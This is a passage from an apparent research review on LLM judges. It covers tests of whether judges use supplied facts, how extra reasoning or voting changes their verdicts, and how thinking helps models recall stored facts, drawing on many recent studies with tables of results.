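These experiments swapped in false references, so they measured what happens when a text conflicts with a judge's beliefs. A study of missing knowledge supplies true facts, often to a judge with no belief on the matter. The experiments are more relevant when the judge has a false belief, for example that every lease belongs on the balance sheet, because the true facts would then conflict with it.

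A true rule is also likely to be more believable than a random swap, and studies of question answering suggest that believability affects whether models follow the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments in which a passage contradicted what a model knew. Models kept their own answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in the passage, but they followed the contrary evidence 96% of the time when it was fluently written. In one condition of *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models followed a contradicting document 95% to 99% of the time.

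Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found a similar pattern with five recent models. They took questions that every model could usually answer and added a document supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases, except on a benchmark of overtly false claims. Krumdick and colleagues' judges fall between these two results, because they often but not always followed wrong references.

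Judges can also rely too much on supplied text. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. From these alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini caught only 1. When they presented the same line as an unverified note, it caught 18. The label on a fact can therefore change how much a judge relies on it, so the needed fact and any placebo should have the same label.

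A judge may accept a supplied rule but apply it incorrectly and reach the wrong verdict. More thinking might then correct the error.

### Checking whether the judge used the fact

The simplest check is to ask the judge to restate the fact after it gives its verdict. Asking earlier would draw attention to the fact and change the test. A judge that can't restate the fact probably didn't use it, but a judge may also be able to restate a fact it didn't use.

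In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let four open models answer a question with a document in the prompt, then replaced the document in the models' working memory. The models could quote the new document, even though it had played no part in their answers.

A stronger check is to change the fact and see whether the verdict changes. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) describes a set of document versions for this purpose, including one that paraphrases the key evidence and one that alters it to support a different answer. For the lease question, the versions might be:

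| Version | Text | Right verdict on $7,875 under this text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "A company may charge the payments for a low-value item evenly over the lease." | Correct |
| Paraphrase | "For a low-value item, a company may spread the payments equally across the lease term." | Correct |
| Altered | "A company may charge the payments for a low-value item when it pays them." | Incorrect |

Under the altered rule, the expense is $3,000 because only the first payment falls before the end of December. A judge that uses the supplied rule should accept an answer of $7,875 in the first two versions and reject it in the third.

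The experiment needs the paraphrase because a judge may change its verdict after any edit. If the altered rule changes 50% of verdicts and the paraphrase changes 8%, the difference of 42 percentage points is a better estimate than 50% of how often the rule's content affects the verdict.

An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the judge may have overlooked the supplied fact. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether the claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that should have mattered. The researchers edited the text being judged, not supplied facts, but a judge could miss a change to a supplied rule in the same way.

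The altered rule is also false, so a judge that knows the real one may reject it. Experimenters can reduce this problem by running the check only on judges that failed a closed-book probe for the rule. They could also invent a country with its own accounting standard, which no judge would have beliefs about. That version would show whether the judge can use a rule of that kind, but not whether it used the real one.

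Experimenters can also let the judge report a conflict between the supplied fact and other information. When Shah and colleagues added this option, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations that the record had wrongly listed as in force. None of the other three judges chose it more than three times. Luo and colleagues' models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their answers, so a judge may have a conflict without reporting it.

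All of these checks sometimes give wrong results, as do the comprehension questions that survey researchers use to test whether people took in what they read. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% passed each question but only 66% passed all three, and Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had absorbed the tips. They show that researchers can recover the true share from three imperfect checks if the checks' errors are independent. They also warn that analysing only the people who pass can bias the result.

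An attribution study should therefore report the effect of supplying a fact across all items and estimate how often the judge used it. If supplying a rule raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and the judge uses it on about 40% of items, the rule's effect on those items may be closer to 25 points. If the judge uses the rule on 90% of items, the same 10-point gain is much better evidence that few of the judge's errors came from not knowing the rule.

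## Giving the judge more thinking

To test for a deliberation error, an experimenter keeps the prompt the same and lets the judge think for longer. If the judge still accepts the answer of $10,500 for the twelve-month lease, a missing fact is one of several possible causes.

### Ways to change the amount of thinking

Some models, such as Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, let users switch reasoning on or off. The same trained model can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, so experimenters can compare two modes that have the same stored knowledge. Switching reasoning off doesn't necessarily eliminate thinking, though. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues asked their judges for a short explanation even with reasoning off, so they compared a little thinking with a lot.

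Other models have effort levels, such as low, medium and high, but these labels don't stand for fixed amounts of thinking. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models in thinking mode, and their averages ranged from 33 reasoning tokens per answer for a Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

A token limit gives more direct control. The experimenter cuts off the reasoning after a chosen number of tokens and makes the model answer. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) tried this with a small model that had to choose between options. Limits of up to 256 tokens did not significantly improve accuracy, because the model used those tokens to restate the task. Beyond 512 tokens, accuracy rose steadily with the limit. An experimenter who tried only 0 and 256 tokens would have wrongly concluded that thinking didn't help.

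Forced continuation keeps a model reasoning after it tries to stop. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes software that blocks the marker ending the model's thinking and adds the word "Wait". The model then produces more text, but its reasoning doesn't necessarily improve. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models on mathematics problems under forced budgets. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while hard problems benefited from up to about 8,000. Beyond 12,000 tokens, extra thinking lowered accuracy overall. These models were solving problems, not judging answers, but a judge forced to continue might also abandon a correct verdict.

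Experimenters can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. This adds computation, but no run can build on another. If the judge has a probability *p* of being right on each run, the majority of *n* runs (*n* being odd) is right with probability

Σ<sub>k > n/2</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With seven runs, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.71, but a probability of 0.2 falls to 0.03. Voting removes errors that come and go and makes consistent errors more certain. It is therefore a useful comparison for longer thinking. If a judge corrects an error when it thinks for longer but not when it votes, the extra thinking did more than average out chance.

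*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) found that voting helped little when judges were already consistent. The judges read 900 conversations in which students explained their mathematics answers to an AI assistant, and decided whether each student had met certain criteria. Moving from one vote to seven raised the judges' agreement with the majority view of three human raters (Cohen's kappa) by at most 0.02. The judges' repeated verdicts already agreed almost perfectly, so voting had few random errors to remove.

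How a judge uses extra computation also matters. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), judges looked for the first wrong step in 3,400 mathematics solutions. They read the whole solution once, read it eight times and voted, or checked each step separately. The solutions averaged 7.6 steps, so the last two methods used about the same amount of computation. The table gives the average F1 score.

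| Judge | One reading | Eight readings | Each step separately | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking each step beat voting by 1 to 4 points. It gave the judges no new facts, but it gave them a procedure and a narrower question, so better instructions may explain some of the gain. QwQ-32B-Preview gained more than 20 points from voting alone, so many of its errors must have varied from run to run.

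### Checking how much the judge thought

Frohn also ran five judges at different effort levels. The table gives their kappa, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. Frohn estimated the token counts from a sample of 20 conversations.

| Judge | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 (0) | 0.700 (70) | 0.743 (119) | 0.742 (181) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 (0) | 0.705 (40) | 0.752 (108) | 0.763 (194) |
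| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 (0) | 0.760 (42) | 0.759 (96) | 0.763 (188) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 (0) | 0.710 (0) | 0.782 (716) | 0.771 (417) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 0.794 (100) | 0.788 (120) | 0.793 (124) |

Higher effort improved accuracy overall, but Frohn found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly sensitive to it. This may be because the experiment barely changed how much the model thought, since it wrote only 24 more reasoning tokens at high effort than at low. Gemini 3 Flash wrote no reasoning tokens at low effort, and its kappa rose only at the levels where it wrote some. It also thought more at medium effort than at high. Studies that report the effect of an effort level should therefore report token counts too.

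The two smallest GPT models did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), in which judges assessed AI agents that operate computers, found the same pattern in some models. It suggests that too small a reasoning budget may cut the written reasoning short, while a model that answers directly can still do some of the reasoning internally.

Turning on thinking may change other settings too. In *HireWatch* (2026), a study of whether models comply with US employment law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at temperature 0 without thinking and at temperature 1 with it. The researchers therefore warned that thinking alone might not explain the difference in results. In Frohn's data, GPT-5.4 Nano with no reasoning had a kappa of 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. At high effort and temperature 1, its kappa was 0.742. An experimenter who compared only the first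 and last figures would have credited thinking with a gain of 0.18 that came entirely from the temperature.

### Why comparing two models is weaker

Some researchers compare a model that reasons with a different model that doesn't. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 75.5, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is more than twice as large, scored 61.2. The paper takes this as a sign that the ability to reason makes a model a better judge. But their training differed, so the two models may also differ in what they know, how well they check mathematics and how strict they are.

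Reasoning models can also do worse in such comparisons. Frohn cites a 2025 study by Yoshida in which two OpenAI reasoning models graded essays less accurately than an OpenAI model that doesn't reason, partly because models tended to give higher marks than the experts. The reasoning models may have learned a more generous standard, so the result doesn't show that thinking made the grading worse.

The result may also depend on the token budget. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the ranking of models reversed as their budgets changed.

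Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Turning on reasoning in a Qwen3 model raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model's size. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained further to reason was 13 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B itself. The additional training and differences between the Llama and Qwen3 models may each have contributed to this larger gain.

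### Where thinking helped

Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 as judges on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, about 5,400 test items in total. The judges picked the better of two answers. With reasoning on, they used roughly 6 to 19 times as many tokens, and accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. Most of the benefit came in mathematics and coding, not in knowledge or safety.

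One of their examples shows how thinking can correct a verdict. A mathematics question required the judge to count the factors of 7 in the numbers from 1 to 50. The number 49 counts twice, because it is 7 × 7. Without reasoning, the judge preferred an answer that miscounted 49, because that answer had the more detailed explanation. With reasoning, it added the extra factor from 49 to the seven multiples of 7, got 8, and chose the other answer.

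In another example, on a medical question, reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Without reasoning, the judge had picked the right answer partly for a poor reason, that it was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge relied on a false belief that a different option was correct, and rejected the right answer.

The small gains on knowledge questions don't show that the judges lacked facts. JudgeBench's "knowledge" category, which makes up half the benchmark, consists of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including physics and chemistry. But a physics question may need a calculation as well as a formula.

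*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared thinking with other kinds of help. It also used small Qwen3 models and RewardBench, and showed the models every pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the 4B model's percentage accuracy, and the last column gives the average gain across the four categories.

| Help given | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average gain |
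|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | – |
| Thinking switched on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 10.5 |
| Reference answer from another model | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 6.2 |
| Grading rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 4.9 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 4.5 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 0.9 |

The worked examples were other pairs of answers with the correct verdicts. They made the prompt much longer, so the judge needed about eight times as much computation as it did with no help. Thinking needed less than twice as much computation as no help, but gained more than twice as many points as the examples did. More computation alone therefore can't explain why thinking helped. Combining several verdicts gained less than a point, so most of the errors that thinking corrected weren't random.

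However, whether thinking helped more than the examples depended on the type of question, which the averages don't show. On the reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code, thinking added 19 points and the examples added 2. On safety questions, the examples added more than thinking did, and the rubric added the most.

Thinking also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the order, the judge kept its preference 83% of the time without thinking and 91% of the time with it. Some of the verdicts that thinking corrected may therefore have come from position bias rather than an unchecked step. They still count as deliberation errors under the definition.

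### Changes that cancel out

A judge may give different verdicts after more thinking and still have the same accuracy. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had judges grade 200 attempts at problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The judges saw each problem, a correct proof and the attempt, which they scored from 0 to 7. A score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

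Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and about 10,400 at its high setting. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the human graders' 84.0% of the time at both settings, but ten verdicts changed. Because the totals stayed the same, the high setting must have corrected 5 of the 32 wrong verdicts (16%) and changed 5 of the 168 right ones to wrong (3%).

Grayzel ran Gemini only once at each setting, so the ten changed verdicts out of 200 could all be chance. That is a rate of 5%, about how often Ayyagari found that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on identical inputs. Extra thinking may instead have reliably helped with some proofs and reliably hurt with others. Telling these explanations apart would require several runs of every proof at each setting. Without those runs, an experimenter can't safely conclude from accuracy alone that extra thinking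 did nothing, or from rerunning only the mistakes that it corrected 16% of them.

With ten changes, the difference in accuracy also has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

More thinking can make a judge's scores more consistent without changing their average. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna graded the same exam answers three times. The standard deviation of its scores for the same answer was 8.0% of full marks at low reasoning effort and 3.8% at high effort, but its mean score barely changed. Comparing only mean scores over many answers would miss this reduction in random error.

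Grayzel found a much larger effect for another judge. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the human graders 72% of the time at minimal effort and 84% at its highest setting. A judge that failed every proof in that sample would have matched them about 69% of the time, only about three points less than the model at minimal effort.

Grayzel concludes that effort matters for some models and not for others. But GPT-OSS started from minimal effort, while Gemini started from 2,400 tokens of thinking, which may already have been enough. A fair comparison would also require testing Gemini with almost no thinking.

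### Whether good instructions replace thinking

A judge with clear instructions might need less time to think. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested several prompts with and without a reasoning budget. Each judge read the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it, and looked for facts missing from the note. The researchers prepared 131 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy with one fact removed. A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it rated the incomplete note lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

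| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.570 | 0.670 | 0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| Written by an optimisation program | 0.546 | 0.669 | 0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |
| Engineered by hand, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |

The engineered prompt gave the best result without reasoning and gained almost nothing from a larger budget. But the interval allows a gain of up to 0.07, and the researchers ran that prompt only once with reasoning, so this is weak evidence that good instructions replaced thinking. The true difference between the prompts could be much smaller than the table suggests.

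The program's prompt shows the opposite relationship. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Without reasoning, the judge had at most 1,024 tokens for its whole answer, which was too few to follow the instruction. The same prompt became useful when the limit rose to 12,000 tokens. The program had tested its prompts only at the lower limit, so it could not identify which ones would work best with more thinking.

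Whether instructions can replace thinking also depends on what they contain. In *Grading Needs a Rubric*, judges' effort became unimportant mainly because they had the official answer. With the full rubric, effort changed the average score by at most 0.006 of full marks. With neither the criteria nor the official answer, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from those judges gave with the full rubric by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

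On the safety questions in Jayarao and colleagues' study, however, the rubric helped more than thinking did. The rubrics explained what makes a good refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests. The result makes sense because a judge can't reliably work out someone else's policy by thinking harder.

Experimenters should therefore use the same instructions at every budget and try more than one prompt. In the clinical study, thinking had almost no effect with the engineered prompt but a clear effect with the plain one.

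### When more thinking does not help

If a judge keeps accepting the balance-sheet answer of about $8,000 at every thinking budget, it may not know the exemption for low-value leases. How strongly the result supports that explanation depends on how many errors the extra thinking would have corrected if missing knowledge weren't the problem.

Suppose that of 100 wrong verdicts, 40 come from missing knowledge, 40 from too little thinking and 20 from other causes. An experimenter raises the thinking budget, which corrects half of the errors from too little thinking and 5% of the rest. That leaves 77 errors, of which 38 come from missing knowledge, 20 from too little thinking and 19 from other causes. The share from missing knowledge has risen only from 40% to 49%, so an error's surviving the larger budget is weak evidence that it came from missing knowledge. The share would be 62% if the larger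 budget had corrected 90% of the errors from too little thinking, and only 67% if it had corrected all of them, because errors from other causes would remain.

Extra thinking may fail to help because the judge already had enough or because the increase was too small. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a judge's average agreement with humans was 97.88% at low effort and 97.96% at medium, which looks like no effect. At high effort, agreement rose to 99.07%, eliminating more than half of the disagreements. An experimenter should test several thinking budgets, starting close to zero, and confirm that the judge used them.

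The judge may also use its extra tokens badly. In *OSWorld-Pro*, higher effort generally made two of the judges worse at deciding whether a task was feasible, apparently because they became too optimistic.

The clinical study is an even clearer counterexample to the inference. The judges had the information they needed, because the transcript contained every fact that the notes left out, but more thinking barely helped the engineered prompt. Fox and colleagues then had a model list the transcript's facts and had the judge mark each one as present or absent in the notes. This better way of searching raised the score to 0.786 without any reasoning budget.

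Some judges can't do the task however long they think. The smallest Qwen3 model in Jayarao and colleagues' study picked the better answer in 44.5% of the hard chat comparisons without thinking and 46.6% with it, when guessing would have scored 50%. It scored only 45.8% when given a reference answer and 48.4% when given seven examples. If the model had lacked only facts, the reference should have helped more. It probably lacked the skill to make such hard comparisons.

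The judge may also lack information about the task rather than the subject. On safety questions, thinking raised the 1.7B model's accuracy only from 71.6% to 71.7%, while the rubric, which explained how to treat refusals, raised it to 84.5%.

Finally, the trusted verdict may be wrong or debatable, in which case a careful judge will keep making the same "mistake". In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges made 644 errors at low effort and 623 at default effort. About 80% of these errors (500 at low effort and 504 at default) were on items classed as ambiguous in the benchmark.

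Grayzel examined disputed verdicts. Of 1,000 proofs, three judges passed 45 that the human graders had failed, and failed 76 that the humans had passed. A stronger model graded 40 of these 121 proofs without seeing the earlier scores, and agreed with the judges on 18. This suggests that many of the disagreements were not simple mistakes, though it doesn't prove the humans wrong. The scoring system created other disagreements. Of the 45 proofs that only the judges passed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. The instructions allowed the judges to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so however long a judge thought, if it agreed that a proof deserved a 5, it had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 was a pass.

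When more thinking fails to correct a judge's errors, the result is more informative if the experiment also includes errors that thinking should correct. For the lease question, these could be wrong verdicts on answers that miscount months, made by a judge that has shown it knows the rules. If a larger thinking budget corrects 90% of those errors and almost none of the errors on balance-sheet answers, too little thinking probably didn't cause the balance-sheet errors. The cause could still be a missing standard or a faulty label, so the experimenter would also have to supply the lease rule and see whether the verdicts change.

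## Why more thinking can also supply facts

Suppose a judge accepts the balance-sheet answer to the lease question, then rejects it when given a larger thinking budget. Its rationale now mentions the exemption for low-value items, which wasn't in the prompt. This counts as a deliberation error, but the extra thinking mainly helped the judge remember a rule. The same budget might also correct its verdict on the twelve-month answer, where it has to count months. So when more thinking corrects a verdict, that doesn't show whether the judge needed to reason more or to recall a fact it already stored.

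### Stored facts that models fail to produce

Calderon and colleagues measured how often models fail to produce facts they have stored. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the band Love and Money. To test whether a model has stored it, the researchers show the model the article's text up to just before Paterson's name. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about the missing name. To test recall, they ask, without the passage, who the bassist was and, in reverse, which band Paterson helped form. They word each of these questions in two ways.

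A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test when given the passage. It counts as known only if the model passes all four questions without the passage.

The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking and sorted each fact into one of five profiles. The last three columns give the percentage of facts with each profile.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
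|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of them and GPT-5 about a third. The passage may have helped the models guess some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

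Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of those from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

Models could also recognise answers that they couldn't produce. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but reverse questions for only 74%. When models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. Random guessing can't explain this, because it would get more than half of the eight attempts at a question right less than 3% of the time.

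### What thinking recovers

Thinking recovered 64% of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but didn't know directly (21.5 of 33.7 percentage points in the table). It recovered only 17% of the facts GPT-5 hadn't encoded, based on about 100 facts. Across all the models trained to think, the recovery rate was 40% to 65% for encoded facts and at most 20% for the rest.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find the fact itself.

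If thinking helped only by making answers more varied, it would raise the chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, but it wouldn't make the model right nearly every time. In the models trained to think, thinking improved both results, which counts against this first explanation. The Gemma 3 models lack this training and were only told to reason step by step. In most of them, thinking made an occasional right answer more likely but consistently right answers less likely. Telling an AI judge to reason step by step may therefore help its recall less than switching on a trained thinking mode.

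It is harder to tell recall from inference. The researchers think recall is more likely because each of their questions asks for a single fact and needs no chain of deduction. They acknowledge that the different recovery rates don't rule out inference, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

The recovery rates probably also include some answers that became correct by chance. Rerunning the models without thinking would measure how often this happens. The profiles count facts that a model gained with thinking but not facts that it lost.

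### Filler in place of reasoning

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated which part of the reasoning helps. They gave two sets of 1,000 questions to three models whose thinking can be turned on or off. SimpleQA-Verified contains short factual questions, and EntityQuestions uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Each model answered every question 100 times with thinking on and 100 times with it off, without access to search.

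Thinking helped every model on both sets. On SimpleQA-Verified, it helped no more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones. Few questions had those labels, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that breaking a question into steps wasn't the main benefit.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original text. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 0.206 with thinking off and 0.262 with this filler. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 0.457 to 0.554.

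The model might work better in thinking mode whatever the reasoning contains. To check this, the researchers also tried thinking mode with the phrase written only once. The model did better with the long filler than with the single phrase, so the extra length mattered. A language model performs computation for every token it processes, so even meaningless text gives it more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only until the input was about 2,000 tokens long and then shrank.

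With its real reasoning, the model's accuracy was about 0.279 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.569 on EntityQuestions, though these figures leave out a few questions. When the model gave only one answer, filler therefore provided most of the benefit of thinking. Real reasoning had a clearer advantage over filler when the model had many attempts at each question and only one had to be right.

In one example, the model had to say when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the right year, with thinking. In its reasoning, it only restated the question and planned a search. The model also answered correctly with the long filler, but not with the single phrase.

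Filler also helps with calculation, so a gain from filler doesn't show that the model recalled a fact. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3, a large open model, systems of equations with every value in the prompt. Rows of dots or similar filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. Filler also raised accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions where the model had to recall a fact and add a number to it, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

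Whether filler tokens help depends on the model. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics. A judge that doesn't improve with filler may just be unable to use it.

### Facts taken from the reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues also tested what the content of the reasoning contributes. They used a language model to list the facts in each piece of reasoning, and removed any that only repeated the question or that revealed the right answer or the answer the model had chosen. They then switched thinking off and asked the question again with the remaining facts in the prompt.

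Giving the model the facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked much better than giving it filler of the same length. When the researchers kept thinking mode on but replaced the reasoning with the list of facts, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with its full reasoning, and used far fewer tokens.

For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings in its reasoning. The researchers removed the tenth king from that reasoning and gave the model the remaining facts, and it then answered correctly with thinking off. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

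The researchers removed only statements that linked the right answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in a list of facts. In a stricter version, they removed every mention of it. The facts then helped less, but still more than the filler.

The thinking-off test used the repeated sentence "There is no factual information in the context" as filler. This controlled for length but not for the presence of facts. True facts about another subject would be a better control, because they would show whether factual text on any subject helps the model answer.

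The recalled facts can also be false. The researchers used a model with web search to check each fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still tended to do worse. This doesn't prove the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a model that starts with a wrong guess may generate false facts that support it. Inserting false facts into otherwise sound reasoning would be a more direct test.

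### Switching thinking on and making it longer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) seems to contradict these results. Zhao et al. tested 14 reasoning models without search on three sets of factual questions, and found that more thinking didn't consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed.

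Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Calderon, Gekhman and their colleagues switched thinking on and off. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared shorter with longer thinking, but they also compared thinking on and off for six models. The table shows the results on SimpleQA, the question set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, leave out questions that the model declined to answer.

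| Model | Right, off (%) | Right, on (%) | Right when it answered, off (%) | Right when it answered, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 45 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 15 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8 | 9 |

Turning on thinking more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy, even at low effort, which used about 480 reasoning tokens per question. Using ten times as many tokens brought almost no further benefit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of thinking may be enough for a model to find a fact it has stored, but that more thinking won't produce a fact it lacks. The two Qwen3 models may have lacked most of these facts.

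However, some of the gains may not come from better recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right answers with thinking mainly because it attempted 71% of the questions instead of 42%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same with and without thinking. Thinking may have helped it recall more facts, or just lowered its threshold for answering. GPT-5's improvement is better evidence of recall because its accuracy on attempted questions also rose sharply.

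Longer thinking also made OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b more willing to answer. The share of SimpleQA questions it answered incorrectly was about 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort. In 95% of the new errors, it had declined to answer at low effort. With more thinking, an AI judge might likewise give a wrong verdict where it would otherwise have withheld one.

Two Gemini 2.5 models were exceptions to the plateau. They gained more than 6 percentage points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short. Longer thinking also helped when a model could look things up. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of difficult search questions rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more thinking when it had a search tool, but without one it didn't improve even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens.

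Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the limit. Let *A* be the right answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its final response. Then, for a given question:

*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the model thinks, its response can't reveal more about the answer than the model already contains. If each of *m* possible answers is equally likely, it follows that

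probability of error ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + log 2) / log *m*

Under this formula, a model with no information about a question with 1,000 possible answers must be wrong at least 90% of the time. A judge choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" has only two possible answers, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of zero. Such a judge can be right half the time by guessing. An experimenter therefore can't use the formula to show that a fairly accurate judge must have known the facts.

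### From answering questions to grading answers

Judges also draw on stored facts. In *Judging Against the Reference*, they often did so even when prompted to grade against a supplied reference. Thinking could therefore correct a verdict by helping a judge recall a fact. But the studies of recall tested models on answering questions, and didn't measure how many of a judge's corrected verdicts came from recalled facts.

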